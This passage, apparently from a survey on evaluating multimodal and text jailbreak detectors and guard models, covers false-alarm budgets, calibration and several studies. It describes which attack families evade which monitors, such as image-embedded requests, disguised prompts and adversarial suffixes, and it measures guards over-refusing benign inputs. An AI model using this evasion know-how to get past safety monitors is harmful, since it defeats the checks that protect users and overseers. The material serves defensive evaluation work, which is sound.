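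Passing the blank-picture test does not show that a guard can interpret pictures. A guard that never flags anything would pass, and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, which flagged no blank pictures, flagged 74% of the harmless MME pictures with attack-style wording. It apparently needs a non-blank picture to flag an input, but not a harmful one, so the two tests detect different faults.

### What fine-tuning and the balanced score hide

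Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several general-purpose models on safety data and compared them with the originals. The safety score averages the basic-safety and jailbreak modules, and the reliability score averages the share of inputs passed in the over-sensitivity and hallucination modules. The balanced score is the geometric mean of safety, utility and reliability:

balanced score = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3).

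These are the scores before and after fine-tuning, calculated from the module results:

| Model | Safety | Reliability | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.5 → 87.2 | 88.6 → 76.2 | 84.9 → 85.7 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 47.6 → 79.8 | 95.4 → 64.7 | 76.6 → 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.0 → 87.4 | 72.4 → 55.7 | 79.8 → 77.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 36.3 → 80.5 | 51.1 → 64.6 | 46.1 → 79.2 |
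| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 80.3 → 87.1 | 12.3 → 61.5 | 32.3 → 80.3 |

Wang and colleagues discuss the first two models and conclude that current training methods fail to improve safety and reliability together. That is true of the three models that were already fairly reliable, but the two least reliable models improved on both.

The training data may explain the losses. The harmful examples included MM-SafetyBench and other jailbreaks, while the harmless image examples came from ordinary question sets, including MME. A model trained on this mixture could learn that attack-style wording means "unsafe", because no example paired such wording with a harmless picture. An obvious next step would be to add such pairs to the training data.

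For Qwen3-Omni-30B and MiniCPM-o-4.5, the balanced score rose even though reliability fell by 12.4 and 30.7 points, respectively. After fine-tuning, MiniCPM-o-4.5 flagged 96% of silent recordings, up from none, and its balanced score rose by three points.

A geometric mean has the advantage over an ordinary average that a guard that blocks everything scores zero. But it can give nearly the same score to guards with opposite faults, even when most deployers would prefer one to the other. The fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 85.7 and OmniGuard-7B scored 86.0. Qwen3-Omni-30B caught 92% of MM-SafetyBench attacks and flagged 47% of the harmless pictures with attack-style wording, while OmniGuard-7B caught 35% and flagged 3%.

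The formula also sets how much a false alarm counts without using the base rate of attacks. Suppose the safety score were a detection rate, and a guard with 80% detection let its false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs rise from 0.1% to 2%. Raising detection to about 81.6% would restore the balanced score. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, the guard would catch 16 more attacks per million inputs but raise about 19,000 more false alarms, or roughly 1,200 for each extra attack caught. Someone might want that trade for weapons instructions, but here it results from the formula and not from a deliberate choice.

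### Blind guards and inaccurate guards

Instead of removing the harmful content, Zhang and colleagues moved it. WildGuard and the text-only Llama Guard 3 missed every request shown as a picture. That result alone could mean that the guards are inaccurate on pictures, or that their thresholds are too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two sets of 100 benign requests, one of ordinary requests and one of requests chosen to look suspicious:

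| Guard | Format | Harmful blocked | Suspicious-looking benign blocked | Ordinary benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Typed | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Typed | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Typed | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

Youden's J, in percentage points, is the percentage of harmful requests blocked minus the percentage of benign requests blocked. On typed requests, WildGuard scores 22 against the suspicious-looking benign set and 87 against the ordinary benign set, so it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though not very well when the harmless ones look suspicious. On pictures, both text-only guards score exactly zero.

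J was zero here because the test software dropped the picture before calling the guard, and every harmful picture came with the same typed line asking the model to answer the question shown. The guard therefore received the same few words 100 times and gave the same answer each time. A J of zero could also come from a guard that blocks 30% of everything at random. A different threshold may improve an inaccurate guard, but it can't help one that receives identical input for every request.

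If WildGuard had flagged that line, it would have blocked all 100 harmful pictures and had a 100% detection rate, even though it still couldn't see them. Only the benign pictures would have revealed the problem, because it would have blocked all of those too.

GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images, does about equally well in both formats but raises more false alarms. It blocked 11 of 100 ordinary requests shown as pictures, while the text-only guards blocked none.

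### Who produced the refusals

Moving the content also changes which part of a system does the refusing. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as the guard's if it exactly matches the guard's fixed refusal text. They warn against counting answers that merely resemble it, because some of those would be the model's own refusals. A language-model judge then counts refusals among the remaining answers, and

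guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals).

They applied this to WildGuard in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, with 100 harmful requests in each condition. In two of the three conditions, the requests were disguised as programming or logic exercises:

| What WildGuard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed line, with the request in the picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
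| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A paper that reported only total refusals would credit WildGuard with all of them in every row. In the middle row, the realistic case for typed attacks, more of the refusals came from the model than from WildGuard.

However, the share measures attribution, not efficacy. It depends on the order of the parts, because a guard that reads the input first is credited with blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were typed without a disguise, so its share was 100% with both models. But it lowered the ASR only from 5% to 0% for InternVL3-8B, which refuses 96 of these requests without help, compared with a drop from 45% to 0% for Pixtral-12B, which refuses 14. A system can also be safe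 when the guard's share is 0%, as long as something other than the guard makes it safe.

The middle and bottom rows come from one guard, two models and two disguises. Each condition had 100 requests, so a count of 28 blocks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 37%, and the small differences within the middle row could be due to chance. The gap between 28 and 98 is far too large to be due to chance, and a second round of data collection produced almost the same counts.

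### Showing a defense the plain request

The case in the bottom row of that table can't occur in real use, because if a deployed guard could read the plain request behind a disguise, the disguise would already have failed. It can easily occur in a test, because the tester has the original request on file and may feed it to the defense by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this flatters three defenses. In addition to WildGuard, they tested the caption-based defense ECSO and SemanticSmooth, which rewords the prompt several times and chooses among the resulting answers by vote. The table gives the fall in ASR, in percentage points, across two models and two disguises:

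| Defense | When it reads the plain request | When it reads what the attacker sent |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 38 to 59 | 9 to 20 |
| ECSO | 8 to 38 | −4 to 7 |
| SemanticSmooth | 2 to 57 | 4 to 58 |

WildGuard still had a real benefit, but a much smaller one. None of ECSO's changes was statistically significant when it received only what an attacker would send. In a related test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO's reduction in attack success rate shrank from 63 points to three.

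SemanticSmooth's results barely changed. It protects the model by rewording the attacker's prompt, and it uses the plain request only to choose among answers already written. Its range is so wide because how well it works depends on how the request is disguised.

Zhang and colleagues expected ECSO's inflation to come from the step where the model judges whether its first answer was harmful, so they tested the effect of giving the plain request to one step at a time. It made no significant difference at the judging step. At the final step, which writes the new answer, it lowered ASR by 18 and 26 points on the two models with the programming disguise. The plain request lowered ASR by giving the model an undisguised request to answer, which it was more likely to refuse, rather than by helping ECSO recognize the attack. The test therefore measured the defense on a different input from the one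 used in the attack.

This mistake is easy to make with existing tools. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other test setups and of a widely used image jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark stores the plain request and the attacker's text side by side without marking which is which. They found no other published result that the mistake had inflated. Testers can rule out the mistake by logging the exact text that each step of a defense receives.

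### Attaching any image can change the refusals

The configuration that refused 74% to 100% of benign requests on Gemini models combined SAGE, a safety prompt that asks for a two-stage check of every request, with an unrelated image. It held ASR to between 0% and 8% on those models. The refusal rates for 100 benign requests show where the cost came from:

| Model | No defense, no image | No defense, image | SAGE, no image | SAGE, image |
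|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 79% | 71% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 21% | 47% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 20% | 59% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 63% | 14% | 23% |

Attaching the image caused some of these refusals, independently of SAGE. With no defense, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate from 11% to 78%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, SAGE reduced the refusals that the image had caused.

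*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by several of the same researchers, tested this effect by attaching a blank white image to typed requests, with no defense in place. On harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On plainly neutral requests, the image had almost no effect on three of the four models.

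The image did improve safety somewhat. Claude's ASR on a matching set of harmful requests fell from 18% to 0%. Random extra refusals would have lowered it only to about 8%, so Claude was not refusing at random. But this result rests on only 18 successes in 100 requests, and the other models' ASR changed by six points or less.

These results make a blank image unreliable as a neutral control. Black and white blanks differed by 22 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a larger blank raised refusals by 16 points on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. On Pixtral-12B, a blank image raised the ASR from 48% to 81%. Testers who blank the image therefore need to run the undefended model on the same blank, or the effect of attaching an image will look like an effect of the defense. Zhang and colleagues had this control for ECSO. In that experiment, the unrelated image barely changed how often the two open models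 refused benign requests, so it can't explain the inflation they found.

### Test questions that don't need the image

A guard can also appear to be a multimodal detector because the benchmark can be solved from only one of its inputs. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested for such shortcuts with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. It paired each of 198 MOSSBench photographs with one benign and one harmful request. On Qwen3-VL-8B, probes had an AUROC of 0.94 with the real photographs and 0.96 with a plain gray image instead, so the wording of the requests was enough to tell harmful from benign.

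MSSBench, where a question's safety is supposed to depend on the picture, has the opposite weakness. Each of its 578 pictures has the same label for every request, and probes without access to the request had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on pictures outside their training data.

To close both shortcuts, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues built groups of four inputs by combining each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with each of two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act in it. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A detector that uses only the image gives both requests about the hazardous scene the same score, so it ranks the unsafe input first at most half the time. Its AUROC can still reach (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or 0.83, because the unsafe input can score higher than both inputs with the safe scene and ties with the other input with the hazardous scene.

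Probes given both inputs ranked the unsafe case first in 96% of groups on Qwen3-VL-8B and 93% on the smaller SmolVLM2. These models therefore contain the information needed to judge the two inputs together. Using it in a filter is harder, because probes trained on one public benchmark and tested on another had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67.

The opposite test removes the text and leaves the picture. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that, in this test, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.0025 on pictures of weapons and 0.19 on pictures of violence. A difference in policy may explain part of these low scores, since a photograph of a weapon is not a request for anything. But the guard accepts images and almost never flags the weapons in them, so it probably bases most of its verdicts on the text.

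## Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm budget

A deployer who can accept blocking 1% of benign inputs needs to know what share of attacks a detector catches at that false-alarm rate. An evaluator first runs the detector on benign calibration inputs and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score. The evaluator then measures the false-alarm rate on benign inputs from a separate source, because it can differ from the intended 1%. Finally, the evaluator measures the detection rate for each family of attacks at the same threshold.

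Most researchers who have measured detection rates at a fixed false-alarm budget tested detectors only on text. Their exact figures may not hold for images or audio, but a badly chosen threshold can cause the same problems in any detector that produces a score.

### Thresholds that fail on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors based on internal signals on four text-only models and twelve families of jailbreaks. MTK, from the paper on manifold trajectory kinetics, compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with the paths of stored benign and malicious examples. GradSafe compares the gradients that prompts produce. The other two are HiddenDetect and a linear probe trained on activations.

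They first set each threshold for a 5% budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of curated instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false-alarm rate was then between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. These are the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Attacks detected, threshold from Dolly | Attacks detected, threshold from ToxicChat |
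|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |

A paper that calibrated and tested on Dolly could report that MTK catches 96.5% of attacks with 5% false alarms. On ToxicChat, the same threshold blocks almost a quarter of harmless prompts. A threshold that keeps false alarms near 5% on ToxicChat catches only 57% of attacks.

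Chance explains part of the excess. Only about ten of the 200 calibration prompts lie above a 5% threshold, so sampling error alone could push the real rate to about 9%. But the kind of calibration prompt mattered more than the number of prompts, since most of the measured rates were above 9% and MTK had fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat.

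Detectors seem to raise unusually few false alarms on Dolly. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on text datasets, each time leaving out the dataset used for testing. With the threshold at 0.5, the probes flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts, 7.6% of prompts from another general collection and 17.4% of emails from the Enron archive. A company that calibrated an email assistant's filter on Dolly would get far more false alarms than it planned for.

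Thresholds carried over better, though not exactly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, the two sets of real users' prompts. Deployers should therefore calibrate on their own traffic if they can. Unlabeled attacks in that traffic have little effect on the calibration if they are rare. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic has a false-alarm rate of at least 0.9%.

### Detection by attack family

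Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts and looked at each family separately. The table gives some of MTK's detection rates at the 5% budget:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adversarial suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
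| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Jailbreaks collected in the wild | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| Average of all twelve families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

Since attackers can choose the attack family, the lowest detection rate in a column may matter more than the average. AUROC barely reflects the gaps in detection rates. For SAA, MTK's AUROC was 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3, but MTK caught almost none of these attacks on Llama-3 at the fixed false-alarm budget.

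The suffix itself seems to hide SAA prompts from MTK on the Llama models. In a larger set of 850 different harmful requests, MTK detected 11% on Llama-2 and 1% on Llama-3 with the suffix attached. Without it, MTK detected 94% and 97%.

Detection can also change abruptly near the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. In the test set of 500 benign prompts, that is an increase from 27 false alarms to 38. The 95% confidence interval for the lower rate is about 3.7% to 7.7%, so the test can't show whether a deployed detector with a 5% budget would miss most SAA attacks or catch them all. Reporting detection at several nearby budgets would reveal such a jump.

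At a 1% false-alarm budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The linear probe reached that figure on Llama-3, with a mean AUROC of 0.938. On the same model, MTK had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. A developer choosing between them by AUROC would have picked the detector that catches less than half as many attacks at this budget.

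The best detector can also depend on both the budget and the attack. Fomin matched a linear probe to the false-alarm rates of two text guards, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and measured these detection rates:

| Attack type | PromptGuard 2, 0.4% false alarms | Probe, 0.4% | Llama Guard 3, 3% false alarms | Probe, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 37% | 46% | 97% | 64% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 20% | 29% | 56% |
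| Instructions hidden in data | 37% | 21% | 27% | 60% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 12% | 15% | 54% |

At a 3% false-alarm rate, the probe caught nearly twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard 3, but at 0.4% it caught fewer than half as many as PromptGuard 2. A single overall detection rate would depend on how many attacks of each type the test contained.

A developer can try to improve detection of a missed attack by adding examples of it, but this may make the detector miss more attacks of other kinds. MTK stores 1,600 example prompts, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with SAA-style prompts and set the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, both fell, SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for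 the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

These Mistral figures start well below the 100% in the table of families because the table uses the random seed that MTK's developers released. The seed determines the stored examples. Across 50 seeds, including the released one, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. By mean AUROC, the released seed ranked first for three of the models and second for Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the developers chose those seeds, but results from one seed are not enough to evaluate MTK.

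### What a multimodal repeat would need

HiddenDetect also appears as a defense in multimodal benchmarks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested an adapted text version, which caught between 0.8% and 26.8% of attacks on average at the 1% false-alarm budget. Both are reasons to test HiddenDetect on images at a low false-alarm rate, but the text results don't show how well it would perform there.

The hardest part of measuring detection rates at a fixed false-alarm budget would be finding benign inputs that resemble what people upload, such as screenshots, receipts, charts and voice messages, together with the text they typed. Evaluators would set the threshold on some of these inputs and check it on others, preferably from a different service. The attacks would need to include several families that use the image or audio differently, such as pictures of text, distracting images and requests split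 between picture and text.

Evaluations should also report the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of upload. Suppose 90% of harmless uploads are photographs and 10% are screenshots, and a filter blocks 1% of the photographs and 8% of the screenshots. Its overall false-alarm rate is 1.7%, but almost half of the false alarms affect people who upload screenshots.

### Using the model's refusals as the standard

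A model that refuses some harmful requests is already a detector, with its own detection and false-alarm rates. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used the model's own false-alarm rate as the budget for its monitors. For each of 15 open models, they counted how many of 536 benign text prompts the model refused, then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number.

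The prompts were deliberately difficult. The harmful ones included requests in slang or with a respectable-sounding justification, and the benign ones included harmless requests with violent words or jailbreak-style wrapping. The median false-alarm rate was 4.5%, and these were the median detection rates:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, reading the end of the user's instruction | 23% |
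| Latent Guard, reading the last position before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

Latent Guard compares a model's activations with its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Reading the activations at the end of the instruction gives a judgment of the request that is fairly independent of the model's refusals, but this method caught fewer harmful requests than the refusals did. Reading them just before the reply caught more, but Mishra and colleagues found that this score closely followed the model's decision to refuse. That makes it a poor safeguard against requests the model readily answers.

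Part of its advantage also came from the method of counting refusals, which searched for stock phrases and missed refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

Matching false-alarm rates shows which detector would be better on its own, but most deployers would run a monitor in addition to the model's refusals. The monitor's value depends on how many of the remaining attacks it catches. At the median rates, the later Latent Guard reading flagged 18% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered. Combined with the refusals, which caught 32% of harmful prompts, it would catch about 44% (32% + 68% × 18%). The combined false-alarm rate could be from 4.5% to 9%, depending on how often both flag the same harmless prompts.

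Readers need to know which benign prompts an evaluator used to set the false-alarm budget, because that choice can change which detector looks better. When Mishra and colleagues set the budget using all 536 benign prompts, a linear probe reading the end of the instruction caught 2 percentage points fewer attacks than the refusals did. When they used only the harmless requests with violent words, the same probe caught 47 points more than the refusals. But its new threshold also flagged 59% of the harmless requests with jailbreak-style wrapping, compared with 4% for the refusals.

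### Prompts and scores that can't be tuned smoothly

Some detectors have no score to calibrate. A developer can ask a language model to label each input safe or unsafe, and each wording of the instructions gives a single operating point. Fomin calls this model a judge, although it reads inputs rather than answers. He tested four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B on 10,054 text prompts, to detect malicious instructions hidden in data such as emails:

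| Instructions | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Instructions that name this kind of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Instructions with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Instructions to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack in the prompt doubled detection and reduced false alarms, so the wording did more than make the model stricter. A paper that compares a new detector with a language model should therefore try several wordings, because a weak prompt could make the new detector look good. In this test, a linear probe caught 68.2% of attacks with a 3.4% false-alarm rate. Its detection rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of the prompt with examples, and 57 points higher than that of the basic instructions.

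The security-analyst version had a high detection rate, but its false-alarm rate varied widely across datasets. It flagged 91.1% of the benign emails in one dataset, which in an email assistant would be little better than blocking everything.

A numerical score can also be too coarse to tune to a small false-alarm budget. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a guardrail in which a language model reads a text conversation and returns a confidence score. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the AUROC is 0.928, but the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is zero.

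Tied scores probably keep the guardrail from being useful within a 1% false-alarm budget. Its precision is 0.968 at both 80% and 90% detection, then drops to 0.500 at 95%. Half of the test conversations were attacks, so a precision of 0.968 at 90% detection means a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and a precision of 0.500 is what a filter gets by blocking everything. The model apparently gives the same high score to most attacks and to about 3% of benign conversations. No threshold can separate inputs with the same score, so the strictest useful setting would already exceed the budget.

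A score with only two values and these error rates would have an AUROC of 0.935, close to the published 0.928. Ties therefore seem to account for most of the result, though OpenAI doesn't give a reason. If so, a deployer who moves the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 may see no change.

Tied scores also make the exact blocking rule important. If 3% of benign calibration inputs share the highest score and the threshold is set at that score, the false-alarm rate on the calibration set is 0% when the filter blocks only scores above the threshold, but 3% when it also blocks scores equal to it. Evaluators should state which rule they used.

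OpenAI's larger models did much better. At a 1% false-alarm rate, GPT-5 detected 99.7% of attacks and GPT-4.1 detected 100%. However, GPT-4.1 had also written the benign conversations by expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues, while the attacks came from three other collections. Some of the separation may therefore come from differences in style rather than signs of an attack.

### Successful attacks, attempts and new attacks

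Measuring a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm budget still requires a definition of an attack. *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Piet and colleagues, includes a method called active monitoring, which tests whether a text prompt works as a reusable jailbreak. It starts with prompts whose answers a moderation tool has flagged. It removes the harmful request from each prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests one at a time, and flags the prompt if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm.

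At a 1% false-alarm rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, but only 81.5% of all attempts. The gap is by design, because an attempt that produces a harmless answer never gets past the first step. The two rates imply that about 85% of the attempts had produced answers that the tool flagged. The 95.9% rate is more relevant to preventing harm, while the 81.5% rate is more relevant to finding accounts that attempt jailbreaks.

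Piet and colleagues also trained a classifier on one month of human-labeled prompts and then retrained it every week on its own labels. It detected 99.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 99.7% at a 0.1% rate. Without retraining, it detected 95.8% at the 0.1% rate over the whole period and 94.5% in the last month, because the jailbreaks changed over time.

The retrained classifier did far worse on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from its training data. It detected 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of prompts from GCG, which adds an optimized suffix. Active monitoring detected 40% and 59%, respectively. Fomin measured a similar but smaller problem with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Papers should therefore identify which attack families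 the developers used for training.

Even a new family is a fixed set of prompts, so testing on it overstates detection against attackers who adapt to the defense. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who bypassed twelve recent defenses with adaptive attacks.

### How many benign inputs a budget needs

Suppose a filter raises no false alarms on 100 benign prompts. If its true false-alarm rate were 3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test therefore only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below α, a clean test needs at least

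n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

benign inputs, or roughly 3/α. A test with some false alarms needs more:

| Rate to stay below | Inputs needed with no false alarms | With one | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 10,500 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | about 9,490 | about 21,000 |

A filter that meets the budget often fails the smallest test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.03% would process 5,990 benign inputs without a false alarm only about 17% of the time. An evaluator who wants to confirm a rate below 0.05% should therefore plan to test many more than 6,000 benign inputs.

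The same formula gives the smallest calibration set that can guarantee a budget. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied it to monitors for text-based AI agents. One test had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed to guarantee even a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold and let the monitor abstain. An abstaining monitor never raises an alarm, so it would be misleading to report its 0% false-alarm rate as a success.

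A threshold set with enough data can still exceed its false-alarm budget if the traffic changes. In another of Gao's tests, attackers hid instructions in the data that an agent read, and 100 benign cases were available for calibration. Three monitors with thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on 75 new cases. If the new cases had been of the same kind as the calibration cases, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. The statistical guarantee was correct, but it covered only the mix of tasks in the calibration data, which differed from the mix in the new cases.

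A fourth monitor in the same test had an AUROC of 0.92 for ranking single attempts, yet at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as about 8%.

Gao counted a case as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt among ten tries at the same task. This is much stricter than counting single attempts. If each safe attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten safe attempts would produce at least one 40% of the time. A chatbot filter that blocks 1% of harmless messages would interrupt 18% of harmless conversations with 20 user messages, if its errors were independent. Anyone setting a false-alarm budget therefore has to specify whether it applies to messages, conversations or users.

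### Confidence intervals and paired tests

Detection rates need confidence intervals too, especially for small families. One family in Tehabsim and colleagues' test had only 19 prompts. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2, or 74%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 88%. The average over families gives this result as much weight as one based on 500 prompts.

Like MMJailBench, with its 60 versions of each intent, many attack sets contain less information than their size suggests. Piet and colleagues built about 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreak prompts by combining 76 jailbreak texts with different harmful requests. If n prompts come in groups of equal size m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the effective sample size is

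n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 3,000 prompts in groups of 40 and a correlation of 0.5 between prompts within each group, the effective sample size is about 146. A detection rate of 90% would then have a margin of error of about five percentage points, compared with one if the prompts were independent. Evaluators can account for this with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random and recalculates the rate each time.

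Comparing two detectors on the same attacks calls for a paired test. Suppose one detector catches 400 of 500 attacks and another catches 380. If the evaluator treats these as separate samples, the difference of 4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5, so it could easily be due to chance. But if the detectors disagree on only 40 attacks, with the first catching 30 and the second 10, the margin of error is about 2.5 points and the difference is significant. McNemar's test uses only these disagreements, because attacks that both detectors catch or both miss provide no evidence about which is better.

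At a fixed false-alarm budget, the threshold is uncertain as well. The thresholds in Mishra and colleagues' study depended on about 24 flagged benign prompts per model, so a different sample could have moved them. The researchers therefore resampled both harmful and benign prompts 1,000 times and set the threshold again for each sample. When they compared two monitors, they used the same resampled prompts for both.

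Gao's results show why the comparison needs repeating at each false-alarm budget. On a dataset of high-stakes requests, adding activation data to a text-based monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points at the 5% budget (95% interval 15 to 43). At the 10% budget, the gain was 8 points (−2 to 22), so it is unclear whether the activations helped there.

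## False alarms in deployed systems

Test sets of harmless inputs can only approximate what people send to a chatbot. An operator can instead run its filter on real traffic, and Anthropic has published several such measurements since 2025. They are closer than benchmark figures to the false-alarm rate a deployer needs, but they cover different systems, differ in what is counted, and don't include a separate rate for images.

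### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two guard models for Anthropic's Claude. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as Claude generates it and can stop it partway. Both are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

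In the best-known result, the classifiers raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded model and increased compute use by 23.7%. The refusal increase was measured on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers in this test screened only for help with chemical weapons.

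The paper describes three versions of the system, and they had very different refusal rates:

| Version | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Test against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% | Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people |
| Improved version with the same scope | About 1.74% | A sample of the attacks written for the prototype |
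| Version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without it | Automated jailbreaks, of which it blocked 95% |

The people who spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak were attacking a filter that refused almost half of ordinary traffic. Quoting that result next to the 0.38-point false-alarm figure combines one system's detection with another's false alarms. The 95% detection rate does come from the same system as the 0.38 points, but it was measured on a fixed set of attacks, and the unguarded model already blocked 14% of them.

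The average over all traffic also understates false alarms for the users most likely to run into the filter. On 1,000 chemistry-related prompts from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false-alarm rate was 26.05% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but only 1.50% on those in MMLU, a broader exam-style test. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so they attribute the mistakes mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry.

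### Comparing 0.38% with 0.05%

The successor has a much lower headline figure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that it flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million, over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. This was a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without affecting the answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% as an 87% drop.

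The two figures are not directly comparable. The new figure, 0.05%, includes queries that Claude would have refused anyway, while the older figure, 0.38 points, includes only extra refusals. This makes the new figure look worse than it is. The change of unit makes it look better, because the older figure is a share of conversations and the new one is a share of queries. If every query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a conversation with eight queries would have about a 0.4% chance of at least one flag, which is close to the older figure. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower the 0.4%, but some of the 87% reduction may still come from the change of unit.

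A fairer comparison is available in the same paper, because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design and measured it alongside three newer ones:

| System | Flagged per million queries | Computing cost relative to the rebuilt first design | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
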